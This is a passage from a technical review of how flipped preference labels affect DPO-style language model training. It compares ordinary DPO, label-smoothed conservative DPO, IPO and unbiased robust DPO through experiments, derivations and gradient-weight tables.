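The UltraFeedback results are the most reliable evidence on moderate noise. Luo and colleagues trained three models at each flip rate and tested them on 2,000 prompts, with a separate reward model as the judge. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.8 points. Flipping the first 10% of labels lowered the score by about 4 points, the second 10% lowered it by about 4 more, and the third by 7. The harm therefore accelerated as noise increased, as Gao and colleagues also found.

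On GSM8K, flipping 30% of the labels reduced performance by 16.6 points, close to the 15.5-point drop on UltraFeedback. The model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and how often it is right, also rose from 0.10 to 0.16. Flips pull the learned preference probabilities towards one half, which should worsen calibration somewhat.

Other recent tests also showed clear harm. *CompassDPO* (2026) describes ordinary DPO as highly sensitive to flip rates of up to 30% on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) used the larger Mistral-7B and SimPO, a relative of DPO that works without a reference model. Flipping 20% of the UltraFeedback labels lowered the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 32.1% to 25.1%.

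The two columns from Liang and colleagues fit this pattern less well. On TL;DR, flipping the first 10% of labels lowered the result by almost 15 points, and flipping another 10% lowered it no further. With 40% of labels flipped, the trained model did worse than its starting model, whereas the much smaller model of Gao and colleagues still improved on the same task with 45% flipped. On Anthropic-HH, flipping labels made no clear difference at any of the rates tested.

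Chance may explain some of the uneven steps on TL;DR. In the same experiment, a label-smoothed version of IPO gained 19 points when Liang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels. The added errors are unlikely to have caused such a large gain, so individual training runs probably varied a lot.

Errors already in the data may explain why DPO lost its advantage sooner. Gao and colleagues started with no errors relative to their gold reward model, which both supplied the labels and judged the responses. Liang and colleagues added flips to human labels. If 20% of those labels were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would correct some of the errors and leave 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44% of labels wrong, which is on the steepest part of Gao and colleagues' curve. Existing errors do not explain the large drop after the first 10% of flips, which would raise the total only from 20% to 26%.

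Liang and colleagues suggest that Anthropic-HH was less sensitive to label noise because they had already fine-tuned the starting model on its preferred responses, which left less for DPO to improve. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned their dialogue model on preferred responses from the same source, and noise still reduced its win rate sharply. The difference may also come from the DPO data. Gao and colleagues used new responses labelled by the gold reward model, while Liang and colleagues used the original pairs and labels. If the signal in those original labels was weak or inconsistent, DPO would gain little from them even without added noise, so flipping more labels would remove little benefit.

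### Training length, β and extra data

Longer training does not always make noise more harmful. After one pass over UltraFeedback, the models of Luo and colleagues had win rates of 37.8% with no labels flipped, 33.6% with 10% flipped, 30.1% with 20% and 26.4% with 30%. The second pass improved the model at every flip rate. But in the ROPO experiment with 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B did worse after three passes than after one.

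The training method may explain part of this difference. Luo and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This can make individual pairs harder to memorise, and one pass may have been too short. Stopping after one pass would have prevented some memorisation in the Mistral run but lowered the Qwen model's result by 8 points at a flip rate of 30%.

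The value of β also affects which kind of harm matters. Luo and colleagues used β = 0.01, which is so small that shrinkage explains little of their 15.5-point loss. Limited data is a more likely cause, because most comparisons have only one label and the model has to infer the general preference from examples that contradict each other. At the β of 0.5 that Gao and colleagues used, shrinkage could also do substantial damage.

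In all these experiments, flipped labels replace correct ones, so the results don't measure what happens when a developer buys more noisy labels and adds them to existing data. Liang and colleagues generated 80,000 new pairs for TL;DR, had Qwen-Max label them without human checks and added them to the original data. The win rate of ordinary DPO against the starting model rose from 73.2% to 78.4%, although the new labels certainly included errors. Additional noisy labels can help as long as they are right more often than wrong and the errors are not systematic.

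### Flips that favour a feature

Gao and colleagues found that the three types of noise they tested do similar harm, but none of these types favours a feature such as length. Luo and colleagues simulated flips that do favour such a feature. They replaced the language model with a linear model, for which they knew the true direction of preference, and averaged the results over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

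The model fitted to corrected labels learned a direction about 9 degrees from the true one. With ordinary DPO, the learned direction was 22 degrees away under random flips and 34 degrees away when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The same overall flip rate therefore did more harm when the errors had a common direction.

The direction of the label flips also mattered in a language model experiment by Cho and colleagues. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH and flipped labels either at random or to favour shorter replies. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped to favour shorter replies, Dr. DPO, a loss designed for noisy labels, ranked test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO.

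Deliberately chosen flips do more harm than the same number of random flips, so Im and Li expect their error bound to rise when it has to cover the worst possible choice of flips.

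## Label smoothing: conservative DPO

Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing, the simplest remedy for flipped labels, to DPO. It weights the loss for the label in the data by 1 − ε and the loss for the opposite label by ε. The user chooses ε, the assumed flip rate, which need not equal the true rate η.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a public implementation, describes cDPO as DPO under the assumption that labels are noisy with some probability. According to a comment in PyTorch's code, the setting encodes uncertainty about the labels. Matching ε to η does not make cDPO correct the noise, though these descriptions could easily suggest that it does. With unlimited data, cDPO ends up further from the clean preferences than ordinary DPO does. However, it limits how far training can push the model on any one pair, which can help when the model would otherwise memorise wrong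 labels.

### Label smoothing in classification

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing for image recognition in 2016. Ordinary training pushes a network to give the labelled class a probability of 1. Label smoothing mixes that target with an equal share for each of the K classes. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) writes the smoothed target as (1 − ε)y + ε/K, where y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the labelled class gets a target of 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. The loss now rises once the network's probability for the labelled class exceeds its target, so the network can no longer keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident.

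Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that smoothing often improves accuracy on new data and brings a network's confidence closer to how often it is right. They also found that a network trained with smoothing was a much worse teacher for a second network, because smoothing had removed information about which classes resemble each other.

In *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020), Lukasik and colleagues examined how label smoothing affects training when some labels are wrong. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) reports that they found benefits similar to those of loss correction, which uses known error rates to undo the effect of wrong labels on the loss. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derives the best level of smoothing for noisy data and supports the result with experiments,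 but leaves open whether smoothing helps when the labels are clean.

The similarity between label smoothing and loss correction is surprising, because correction makes predictions more extreme and smoothing makes them less extreme. But shrinking predictions does less harm in a classifier than in a language model, because a classifier only has to rank the right class first.

### The cDPO loss

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues credit the version for preference pairs to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper. They give the loss as

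loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The first term is the DPO loss on the given label, and the second is the loss on the reversed label. With K = 2, the classification formula would give the reversed label a weight of only ε/2, so ε = 0.1 in cDPO is as strong as ε = 0.2 in a two-class classifier.

The loss has a simpler form. Because σ(−m) = e^(−m) σ(m), log σ(−m) equals log σ(m) − m. Substituting this gives

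loss = −log σ(m) + εm

The cDPO loss is therefore the DPO loss plus a penalty of ε times the margin. For the pair with a margin of 0.7 and a DPO loss of 0.40, smoothing with ε = 0.1 raises the loss only to 0.47. At a margin of 8, the DPO loss is 0.0003 and the penalty is 0.8, so the penalty makes up almost all of the loss.

The gradient weight falls by the same constant, from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε. It reaches zero when σ(−m) = ε, that is, at

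m = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

This target margin is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. At the target, the model gives the label a probability of 1 − ε. Above the target, the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin.

| Margin m | DPO weight | cDPO weight, ε = 0.1 | cDPO weight, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
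| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.19 |

cDPO makes the same reduction for every pair, so it does not target suspect labels. Suppose the model favours the better response by a margin of 3. With ε = 0.1, a flipped label has a weight of 0.85, while a correct one has a weight of −0.05. Both labels therefore push the model back towards the worse response.

The penalty on the margin itself helps only on flipped pairs, where a smaller margin is better. If 20% of the labels are flipped, it pushes the margin in the wrong direction on the other 80% of pairs.

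### An upper bound on the likelihood

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also derive cDPO from a statistical model of the noise, which shows where the intuition that it corrects for flips comes from:

1. Assume that each label is flipped with probability ε. The model gives probability σ(m) to the given label being the clean one, so it gives the label in the data a probability of (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m).
2. The standard way to fit such data is to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability.
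3. The logarithm is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the log of a weighted average is therefore at least as large as the weighted average of the logs.
4. With the signs reversed, this gives −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)] ≤ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

The right-hand side is the cDPO loss. Minimising it pushes down an upper bound on the loss that the noise model calls for.

The bound is exact only at m = 0, where training starts, and becomes looser as the margin grows. At ε = 0.2 and m = 3, the likelihood loss on the left is 0.26 and cDPO is 0.65. As m increases further, the likelihood loss levels off at 0.22, while cDPO rises without limit.

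This gap matters because cDPO replaces the likelihood loss with its upper bound and so loses two of its properties. First, the likelihood loss corrects for uniform flips. When ε = η, it matches the observed share of labels by setting σ(m) = P, so with unlimited data it recovers the clean preference probability. Second, it gives little weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts. At ε = 0.2 and m = −3, its gradient weight is 0.12, compared with 0.75 for cDPO.

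Ray Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both losses because averaging either one over random flips does not give the DPO loss on clean labels. They are correct, but the difference moves the minimum away from P only for cDPO. The likelihood loss instead fails to limit memorisation, because on a pair with a single label it keeps falling as the margin grows.

### Smoothing adds to the shrinkage

Flips already pull every learned preference probability towards one half by the factor 1 − 2η, and smoothing does the same again. If a label names the first response with probability q, cDPO averages the given and the reversed label, and its loss is lowest at

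p = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

Substituting q = η + (1 − 2η)P gives

p − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2η)(P − ½)

If P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the better response is labelled as preferred 74% of the time. Ordinary DPO learns a probability of 0.74. With ε set to the true flip rate, cDPO learns 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.644, which is further from 0.9. The formula in Theorem 4.1 of *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) gives the same value.

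| P | Margin on clean labels (DPO) | DPO, η = 0.2 | cDPO, η = ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 |

Smoothing has the same effect on the optimum as randomly flipping more labels. The cDPO loss on a label equals the DPO loss averaged over a further random flip with probability ε. At η = ε = 0.2, the model therefore learns what ordinary DPO would learn from data with 0.2 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 32% of labels flipped. The only difference is that smoothing avoids the extra randomness of actually flipping them.

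The practical harm from smoothing depends on β, as does the harm from the original flips. Suppose the reference model gives both responses the same probability. At β = 0.5 and P = 0.9, a model trained with conservative DPO produces the better response about 3 times as often as the worse one, compared with 8 times as often under ordinary DPO. At β = 0.1, it still produces the better response about 375 times as often.

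Liang and colleagues prove more generally that cDPO is not noise-tolerant. A loss is noise-tolerant if flipping labels leaves its minimiser unchanged. A single counterexample is enough to disprove this, so they consider a dataset with one prompt and one pair, in which every honest annotator prefers the first response:

1. On clean labels, the cDPO loss is lowest at the target margin, ln((1 − ε)/ε).
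2. With a share η of labels flipped, the total weight on the wrong answer rises from ε to ε + η − 2εη. The minimum moves to ln((1 − ε − η + 2εη)/(ε + η − 2εη)).
3. The two margins are equal only if η(1 − 2ε) = 0. If any labels are flipped, this requires ε = ½.

With ε = η = 0.2, the best margin falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The paper's appendix prints the loss with ε and 1 − ε swapped, which reverses the sign of both margins but does not change the conclusion.

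The exception at ε = ½, where flipped labels have no effect, is useless in practice because correct labels have no effect either. The given and reversed labels have equal weight, so the target margin is zero and the model stays at the reference.

Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021) reach a similar result for classification in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*. They study losses that penalise confident outputs, including label smoothing, and prove that these losses become symmetric as the penalty's strength goes to infinity. Symmetry makes a loss robust to noise, so they treat the penalty's coefficient as a way to adjust robustness. In cDPO, the penalty's strength relative to the ordinary loss is proportional to ε/(1 − 2ε), which goes to infinity as ε approaches ½. Changing it also changes how much the model learns from correct labels.

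Ordinary DPO also fails to meet the strict definition of noise tolerance, so it is more informative to compare how closely each method recovers the clean preference probabilities. With unlimited data and uniform flips, cDPO recovers them less accurately than DPO at any ε between 0 and ½.

### The case for smoothing in finite training

Defenders of smoothing can argue that real training sets are finite. Im and Li make a related criticism of analyses that assume training has converged. Smoothing also preserves the correct ranking as long as ε and η are both below one half, because (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2η) is then positive and the model still favours the response that most honest annotators prefer.

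The main argument for cDPO is that it limits memorisation. If a pair has only one label and that label is flipped, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin in favour of the worse response grows. With cDPO at ε = 0.2, the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39 and rises beyond that.

The protection this gives depends on β. The target margin allows the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) relative to the reference model. At ε = 0.2, this factor is 16 for β = 0.5, which is a meaningful restriction. For β = 0.1 it is about a million, so a fully memorised flip can still make the model choose the worse response almost every time. The limit may still help there, because without it the model could keep lowering the probability of good text, with side effects on other prompts.

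The cap applies equally to correct labels. A cDPO model that memorised every pair would have a margin of 1.39 in the direction of the label on each one, whether the label was correct or flipped. It would do less damage than a DPO model on the flipped pairs, but it would still have learned the wrong answer on each. Some correctly labelled pairs also deserve a large margin, such as those in which one reply gives dangerous advice, and cDPO caps those margins too.

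Huang and colleagues describe the choice of ε as a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose again that a label marks the first response as preferred with probability q. The gradient from one label varies randomly, depending on which response is marked. Smoothing multiplies this random variation by 1 − 2ε, but also pulls the average gradient towards a margin of zero. Without smoothing, the gradient is correct on average, while at ε = ½ both labels give the same gradient, so there is no random variation.

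Their Theorem 3.1 finds the value of ε that makes the expected squared error of the gradient as small as possible:

ε = 2q(1 − q)

The optimal ε is 0.18 at q = 0.9, 0.38 at q = 0.74 and 0.5 at q = 0.5. Because it varies by pair, a single ε for the whole dataset smooths clear preferences too much and close ones too little.

The theorem measures error against the distribution of the observed labels, so it leaves out the error that flips introduce. If error is measured against the clean gradient instead, the best ε for P = 0.9 and η = 0.2 falls from 0.38 to 0.31. Smoothing adds to the bias but still helps, because the gradient from a single label has high variance.

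That argument applies to a single label. Over thousands of pairs that share a pattern, the random errors largely cancel but the bias does not, so the formula gives too much smoothing for that pattern. It is better suited to what the model learns about an individual pair, where there is little to average.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion about classifiers that memorise. Loss correction leads to fewer errors than smoothing when an example appears many times and most of its labels are right. But if an example appears only once and its label is wrong, loss correction makes the classifier memorise the wrong answer, while smoothing keeps some weight on the right one. The paper therefore recommends smoothing as the safer choice for rare examples. In preference tuning, this supports cDPO over its main alternative, the unbiased correction, but is weaker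 evidence about how either compares with stopping early.

Smoothing makes little difference in a very short run. When every margin is zero, cDPO gives every pair the same weight, ½ − ε, so its first update points in the same direction as DPO's. At ε = 0.2 the step is 60% as long, which is equivalent to lowering the learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient and remove most of this difference. The two methods differ meaningfully only once margins approach the target, so any benefit from cDPO should appear in runs long enough for the model to start memorising.

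In classification, label smoothing improves the calibration of over-confident networks, and memorisation makes DPO over-confident in the same way. With unlimited data, however, the model that minimises the DPO loss is already under-confident because of flipped labels, and smoothing makes this worse. A developer therefore needs to know whether memorisation or flipped labels have the larger effect on the model's confidence.

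### IPO and its fixed target

IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, also sets a finite target margin, but its response to flips is more convenient. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed it to prevent the unbounded margins that DPO produces when all the labels for a pair agree. They point out that even if only 80% of people prefer a response, the one or two labels in a small sample may all favour it by chance.

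Let h be the change in the log odds between the two responses relative to the reference model, so that m = βh. The IPO loss is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The target for h is 1/(2β), so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference even when the labels are unanimous. The odds change by a factor of at most 2.7 at β = 0.5 and at most 148 at β = 0.1. cDPO allows far larger changes at the same values of β.

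Expressed as a margin m, IPO's target is ½ for any β. cDPO has the same target when ε = 0.38. This comparison assumes both methods sum log probabilities over the whole response. Hugging Face's implementation averages them over the tokens for IPO, so the same β means something different for each method there.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with three responses, where each pair was labelled once and the labels ranked the responses consistently. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO put all the probability on the winning response however strong the regularisation was, whereas IPO stayed near the reference when regularisation was strong. The test confirms the mathematics, but the model was only a list of three numbers, so it could not generalise between prompts as a language model can.

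To see the effect of flips, let q again be the probability that a label names the first response. The average loss is

q(h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − q)(h + 1/(2β))²

Setting its derivative to zero gives h = (2q − 1)/(2β). With uniform flips, 2q − 1 equals (1 − 2η)(2P − 1), so the optimum is

h = (1 − 2η)(2P − 1)/(2β)

Every optimal margin therefore shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2η. At η = 0.2, pairs with P = 0.6 and P = 0.99 both keep 60% of their margin, whereas under DPO the pair with P = 0.99 keeps only 29%.

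The rule also holds when a dataset compares several responses to the same prompt. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimal h for two responses is proportional to the difference between their average win rates against responses drawn from the same source as the data. Uniform flips multiply each win rate's distance from one half by 1 − 2η, so all the differences shrink by the same factor and the inconsistency that flips create in Bradley-Terry data does not arise.

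When P = 1, flips move IPO's best h from 1/(2β) to (1 − 2η)/(2β), and Liang and colleagues conclude from this that IPO is not noise-tolerant. They are right, but a developer can undo this shift by lowering β. With 20% of labels flipped, IPO at β = 0.06 has the same optimum as IPO at β = 0.1 on clean labels. A developer who tunes β by the quality of the trained model's responses would make this adjustment without estimating η. No single β undoes the effect of flips for DPO or cDPO.

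The result requires uniform flips and enough data to average over them. On a pair with one flipped label, IPO still trains the model towards the full target in the wrong direction. The gradient of its squared loss also grows without limit as the model disagrees more with the label, while the gradient weight in cDPO never exceeds 1 − ε. IPO therefore limits the size of memorised errors but does not prevent them.

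### Smoothing in reward-model training

Developers who use RLHF can smooth the labels when they train the reward model. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues did this in 2024 with the cDPO loss and found that it outperformed ordinary RLHF on noisy preferences. For a reward model, m is the score for the preferred response minus the score for the rejected one, and smoothing at ε = 0.1 sets a target gap of 2.20.

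Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest why limiting this gap could help. When all the labels for a pair agree, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, but in practice developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and the difference stays finite. They argue that this underfitting keeps RLHF closer to the reference model than DPO, which has no separate reward model to underfit. With label smoothing, the user deliberately introduces the same kind of underfitting and can set its strength.

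The bias is the same as in cDPO. With η = ε = 0.2 and unlimited data, the reward gap for a pair with P = 0.9 is 0.59, when it should be 2.20. In the later reinforcement learning stage, smaller gaps make the penalty for moving away from the reference model relatively stronger. A developer can lower β to compensate on average, but the gaps for near-unanimous preferences remain too small compared with those for other pairs.

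## Unbiased correction: robust DPO

Robust DPO (rDPO) combines the same two losses as conservative DPO (cDPO), one on the given label and one on the reversed label, but subtracts the second instead of adding it. The subtraction rewards large margins just enough to cancel the average effect of random flips. With unlimited data, uniform flips and the right value of ε, rDPO learns the clean preference probabilities, which neither DPO nor cDPO does. With only one label per pair, however, it pushes a flexible model even harder than DPO does to memorise flipped labels.

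### Deriving the loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) developed the idea for classifiers in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. They wanted a replacement loss whose average over random label flips equals the original loss on the clean label. Training on noisy labels would then give the same signal, on average, as training on clean ones, even if nobody knows which labels are wrong.

For a preference pair, let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss and L(m) the replacement. A flip swaps y_w and y_l, which reverses the sign of the margin. If m is the margin under the clean label and each label flips with probability ε, the requirement is

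(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = ℓ(m)

It has to hold whichever response is the better one, so it also holds with the sign of m reversed:

(1 − ε)L(−m) + εL(m) = ℓ(−m)

These are two linear equations with two unknowns. Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes L(−m). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the solution is

L(m) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the rDPO loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. Putting it back into the requirement verifies it in two lines:

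1. The average over flips is [(1 − ε)²ℓ(m) − ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) + ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − ε²ℓ(m)] / (1 − 2ε).
2. The two terms in ℓ(−m) cancel, which leaves (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m).

The pair with m = 0.7 has a DPO loss of 0.403 on the correct label and 1.103 on the flipped one. At ε = 0.1, the rDPO losses are 0.316 and 1.191. Their weighted average, 0.9 × 0.316 + 0.1 × 1.191, is 0.403, the same as the DPO loss on the correct label.

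Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same formula from the log-odds. They look for a preference score whose log-odds are the same with and without noise, and σ(m)^(1 − ε) / σ(−m)^ε has this property. Its negative logarithm, divided by 1 − 2ε, is the rDPO loss.

The original method allows a different flip rate for each of the two classes. In preference data, the classes are "first response better" and "second response better". One rate is enough if the responses appear in random order and annotators ignore that order. If annotators tend to pick whichever response they see first, the two rates differ. The general formula can handle this if the dataset records the order.

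### Label smoothing with a negative rate

Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the loss simplifies in the same way as cDPO's:

L(m) = −log σ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO adds εm to the DPO loss, so it charges for margin. rDPO subtracts a multiple of m, so it pays for margin. It is therefore exactly cDPO with the smoothing rate set to −ε/(1 − 2ε), which is −0.125 for ε = 0.1, −0.33 for ε = 0.2 and −2 for ε = 0.4.

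Smoothing at a rate s multiplies the distance of every preference probability from one half by 1 − 2s. With the negative rate, this factor becomes 1/(1 − 2ε), which is greater than 1. Combined with the shrinkage from the flips themselves, the optimum is

p − ½ = [(1 − 2η) / (1 − 2ε)] · (P − ½)

If ε = η, the fraction is 1 and the model learns P. For P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, DPO learns 0.74, cDPO 0.644 and rDPO 0.9.

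Like the shrinkage, this correction matters mostly at large β. At β = 0.5, rDPO raises the ratio of better to worse responses in the earlier example from 8:1 back to 81:1, the ratio with clean labels. At β = 0.1, it has little effect on the text the model writes.

In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) study negative smoothing in classification. With three classes and a smoothing rate of −0.3, a picture of a dog gets a target of 1.2 for dog and −0.1 each for cat and deer. These targets add up to 1 but are not probabilities. They penalise the model for assigning any probability to the other classes. For two classes with equal flip rates, Wei and colleagues prove that loss correction, the method behind rDPO, is negative smoothing with r = −2ε/(1 − 2ε). Their r is spread over both classes, so it is twice the rate used here.

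Their theorem also includes forward correction, which is the likelihood loss that cDPO bounds from above. In that case, the equivalence can only mean that this loss and the rDPO loss have their minimum at the same place when data is unlimited. On a single label, the likelihood loss levels off as the margin grows, while the rDPO loss keeps falling.

Another of their results deals with data that would benefit from some smoothing even without noise. If s* is the best smoothing rate on clean labels, the best rate at flip rate η is

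(s* − η) / (1 − 2η)

Suppose s* = 0.1. With 5% of labels flipped, the best smoothing rate is 0.06. At 10% it is zero, because the flips already provide the right amount of smoothing. At 20% it is −0.17, half as strong as the rDPO correction. The formula assumes that training averages over the noise in each label, so it does not cover memorisation.

Experiments with classifiers support the general pattern. On Splice, a small dataset, heavy positive smoothing (r = 0.8) gave 98.0% accuracy with clean labels, and heavy negative smoothing (r = −8) gave 94.3%. With 40% of labels flipped, positive smoothing gave 76.0% and negative smoothing gave 84.5%. The shift in the optimum cannot explain this reversal by itself, because accuracy depends only on which class ranks first. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with negative smoothing often got stuck in poor solutions. Wei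 and colleagues therefore also tried starting from a network trained with the ordinary loss, and reported whichever version did better.

### Gradient weights

The gradient weight of rDPO is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) (Ray Chowdhury et al., Lemma 3.2). The table compares it with the weights of the other two losses at ε = 0.1.

| Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.882 | 1.107 |
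| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 |

rDPO gives every pair more weight than DPO does, including the flipped ones. The correction works because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. Suppose that everyone honestly prefers one response, the model favours it by a margin of 4, and 10% of labels are flipped. The average push towards the better response is 0.9 times the weight at m = 4 minus 0.1 times the weight at m = −4:

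- For DPO, this is 0.016 − 0.098 = −0.082, so training reduces the margin.
- For cDPO, it is −0.074 − 0.088 = −0.162, so training reduces the margin faster.
- For rDPO, it is 0.129 − 0.111 = 0.018, the same push that DPO would give on clean labels.

The extra weight of 0.125 raises the push from correct labels by 0.1125 and the push from flipped ones by 0.0125. The net gain of 0.1 is exactly the amount the flips had removed. Flipped labels' share of the total weight falls from 86% under DPO to 46% under rDPO, even though each flipped label has more weight than before.

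Ray Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that rDPO moves the model in the right direction faster than the other losses. Part of this advantage is only due to larger steps. At the start of training every rDPO weight is 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), so the first step has the same direction as DPO's and is 1.25 times as long at ε = 0.1. Optimisers such as Adam remove most of this difference in length, as they do for cDPO's shorter first step.

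### The price of an unbiased loss

Unlike the DPO weight, which approaches zero on pairs the model has learned, the rDPO weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε). This floor is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.4, even the pairs the model fits best get at least four times the weight that DPO gives them at the start of training.

Averaging correctly over flips also makes the loss on a single label more variable. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate the variance of the loss before its division by 1 − 2ε as

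ε(1 − ε)[ℓ(m) − ℓ(−m)]²

The difference in brackets is −m, so the variance is ε(1 − ε)m². Dividing by 1 − 2ε increases the variance to ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.1 and m = 4, the standard deviation is 1.5, while the clean loss that rDPO estimates is only 0.018.

They point out that the variance is bounded if the model's scores are bounded, but this bound is for the loss before the division, and it grows with the largest margin the model can reach. In practice, the growth with m² mainly makes the loss itself hard to interpret. Training uses the gradient, and the variance that flips cause in the signed gradient weight is ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² at every margin, which is 1/(1 − 2ε)² times the variance under DPO.

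Another problem with rDPO is that its loss can have no lower bound on a finite dataset. The DPO loss cannot fall below zero, so widening an already large margin barely lowers it. Raising the margin from 4 to 8 lowers the DPO loss by 0.018, but at ε = 0.1 it lowers the rDPO loss by 0.52. Raising it from 8 to 12 lowers the rDPO loss by another 0.5. A model that can fit each pair separately can therefore keep lowering its rDPO loss without limit by widening the margins of flipped pairs in the wrong direction.

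Several labels for the same pair help only if enough of them differ from the majority. The average loss has a finite minimum when the share of minority labels is greater than ε. With 20 labels and ε = 0.1, at least three must be in the minority.

The guarantee that Natarajan and colleagues prove for classifiers has the same weakness. It bounds how far the trained classifier's loss on clean data can exceed the best loss in its class. One term of the bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and to the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its members can fit random labels. For a simple classifier, this term shrinks as the data grow. For a language model that can memorise its training pairs, the term may be too large for the bound to guarantee anything. Natarajan and colleagues also state the construction for bounded losses, whereas the DPO loss is unbounded. The averaging itself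 still works at any finite margin.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

If ε is too high, the loss can lack a lower bound even with unlimited data. Suppose that P = 0.9 and η = 0.1, so that 82% of labels name the better response, but the user sets ε = 0.2. The optimum is then

½ + (0.8 / 0.6) × 0.4 = 1.03

No model can assign a probability of 1.03, so no finite margin reaches the target. The average loss keeps falling by about 0.03 for each further unit of margin. The table shows the optimum for the same pair at other settings.

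| Assumed flip rate ε | Target probability | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.78 |
| 0.10 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.96 | 3.11 |
| 0.20 | 1.03 | none |

Setting ε too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, so the result lies between DPO and the clean optimum, whereas setting it too high exaggerates preferences. The target for this pair already reaches 1 at ε = 0.18. The pairs on which people agree most reach this limit first. A closer pair with P = 0.6 gets a target of only 0.63 at ε = 0.2.

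Wei and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in Waveform, another small classification dataset, and trained with no correction or with a correction for each of these rates. On clean labels the ordinary loss was 0.18. The table gives the average loss in the other cases.

| Correction for | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
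| 20% | −28.4 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 30% | −61,893 | −95.0 | 0.19 |

When the correction matched the noise, the loss was 0.19 to 0.22, close to its clean value, as the derivation predicts. Too strong a correction made the loss negative, in one case almost −62,000. The matched losses stayed positive, presumably because the classifier did not memorise individual labels. A language model trained for many passes might memorise them, and its loss could then become negative even with a matched correction.

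A single value of ε that is right on average can also be wrong for particular pairs. Suppose that honest annotators always prefer the better response, that 5% of labels are flipped on clear pairs and 45% on close ones, and that the overall rate is 20%. The target should be 1 for every pair, but at ε = 0.2 the correction overshoots to 1.25 for the clear pairs and reaches only 0.58 for the close ones.

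Systematic errors are worse because rDPO can amplify them. In the earlier example, on the pairs where annotators wrongly favour length, DPO learns a probability of 0.2 for the better response. With ε set to the overall flip rate of 0.2, rDPO lowers that target to zero, which means always preferring the longer response on these pairs. These examples show why ε needs to be chosen more carefully for rDPO than for cDPO (the choice is covered later with the practical settings).

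### Correcting other losses

The same construction works for any loss on a preference pair. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues apply it to IPO, SLiC and the reward model in RLHF, where m is the difference between two reward scores. They also extend it to rankings of several responses, where the corrected loss gives the reported ranking a weight above 1 and every other possible ranking a small negative weight.

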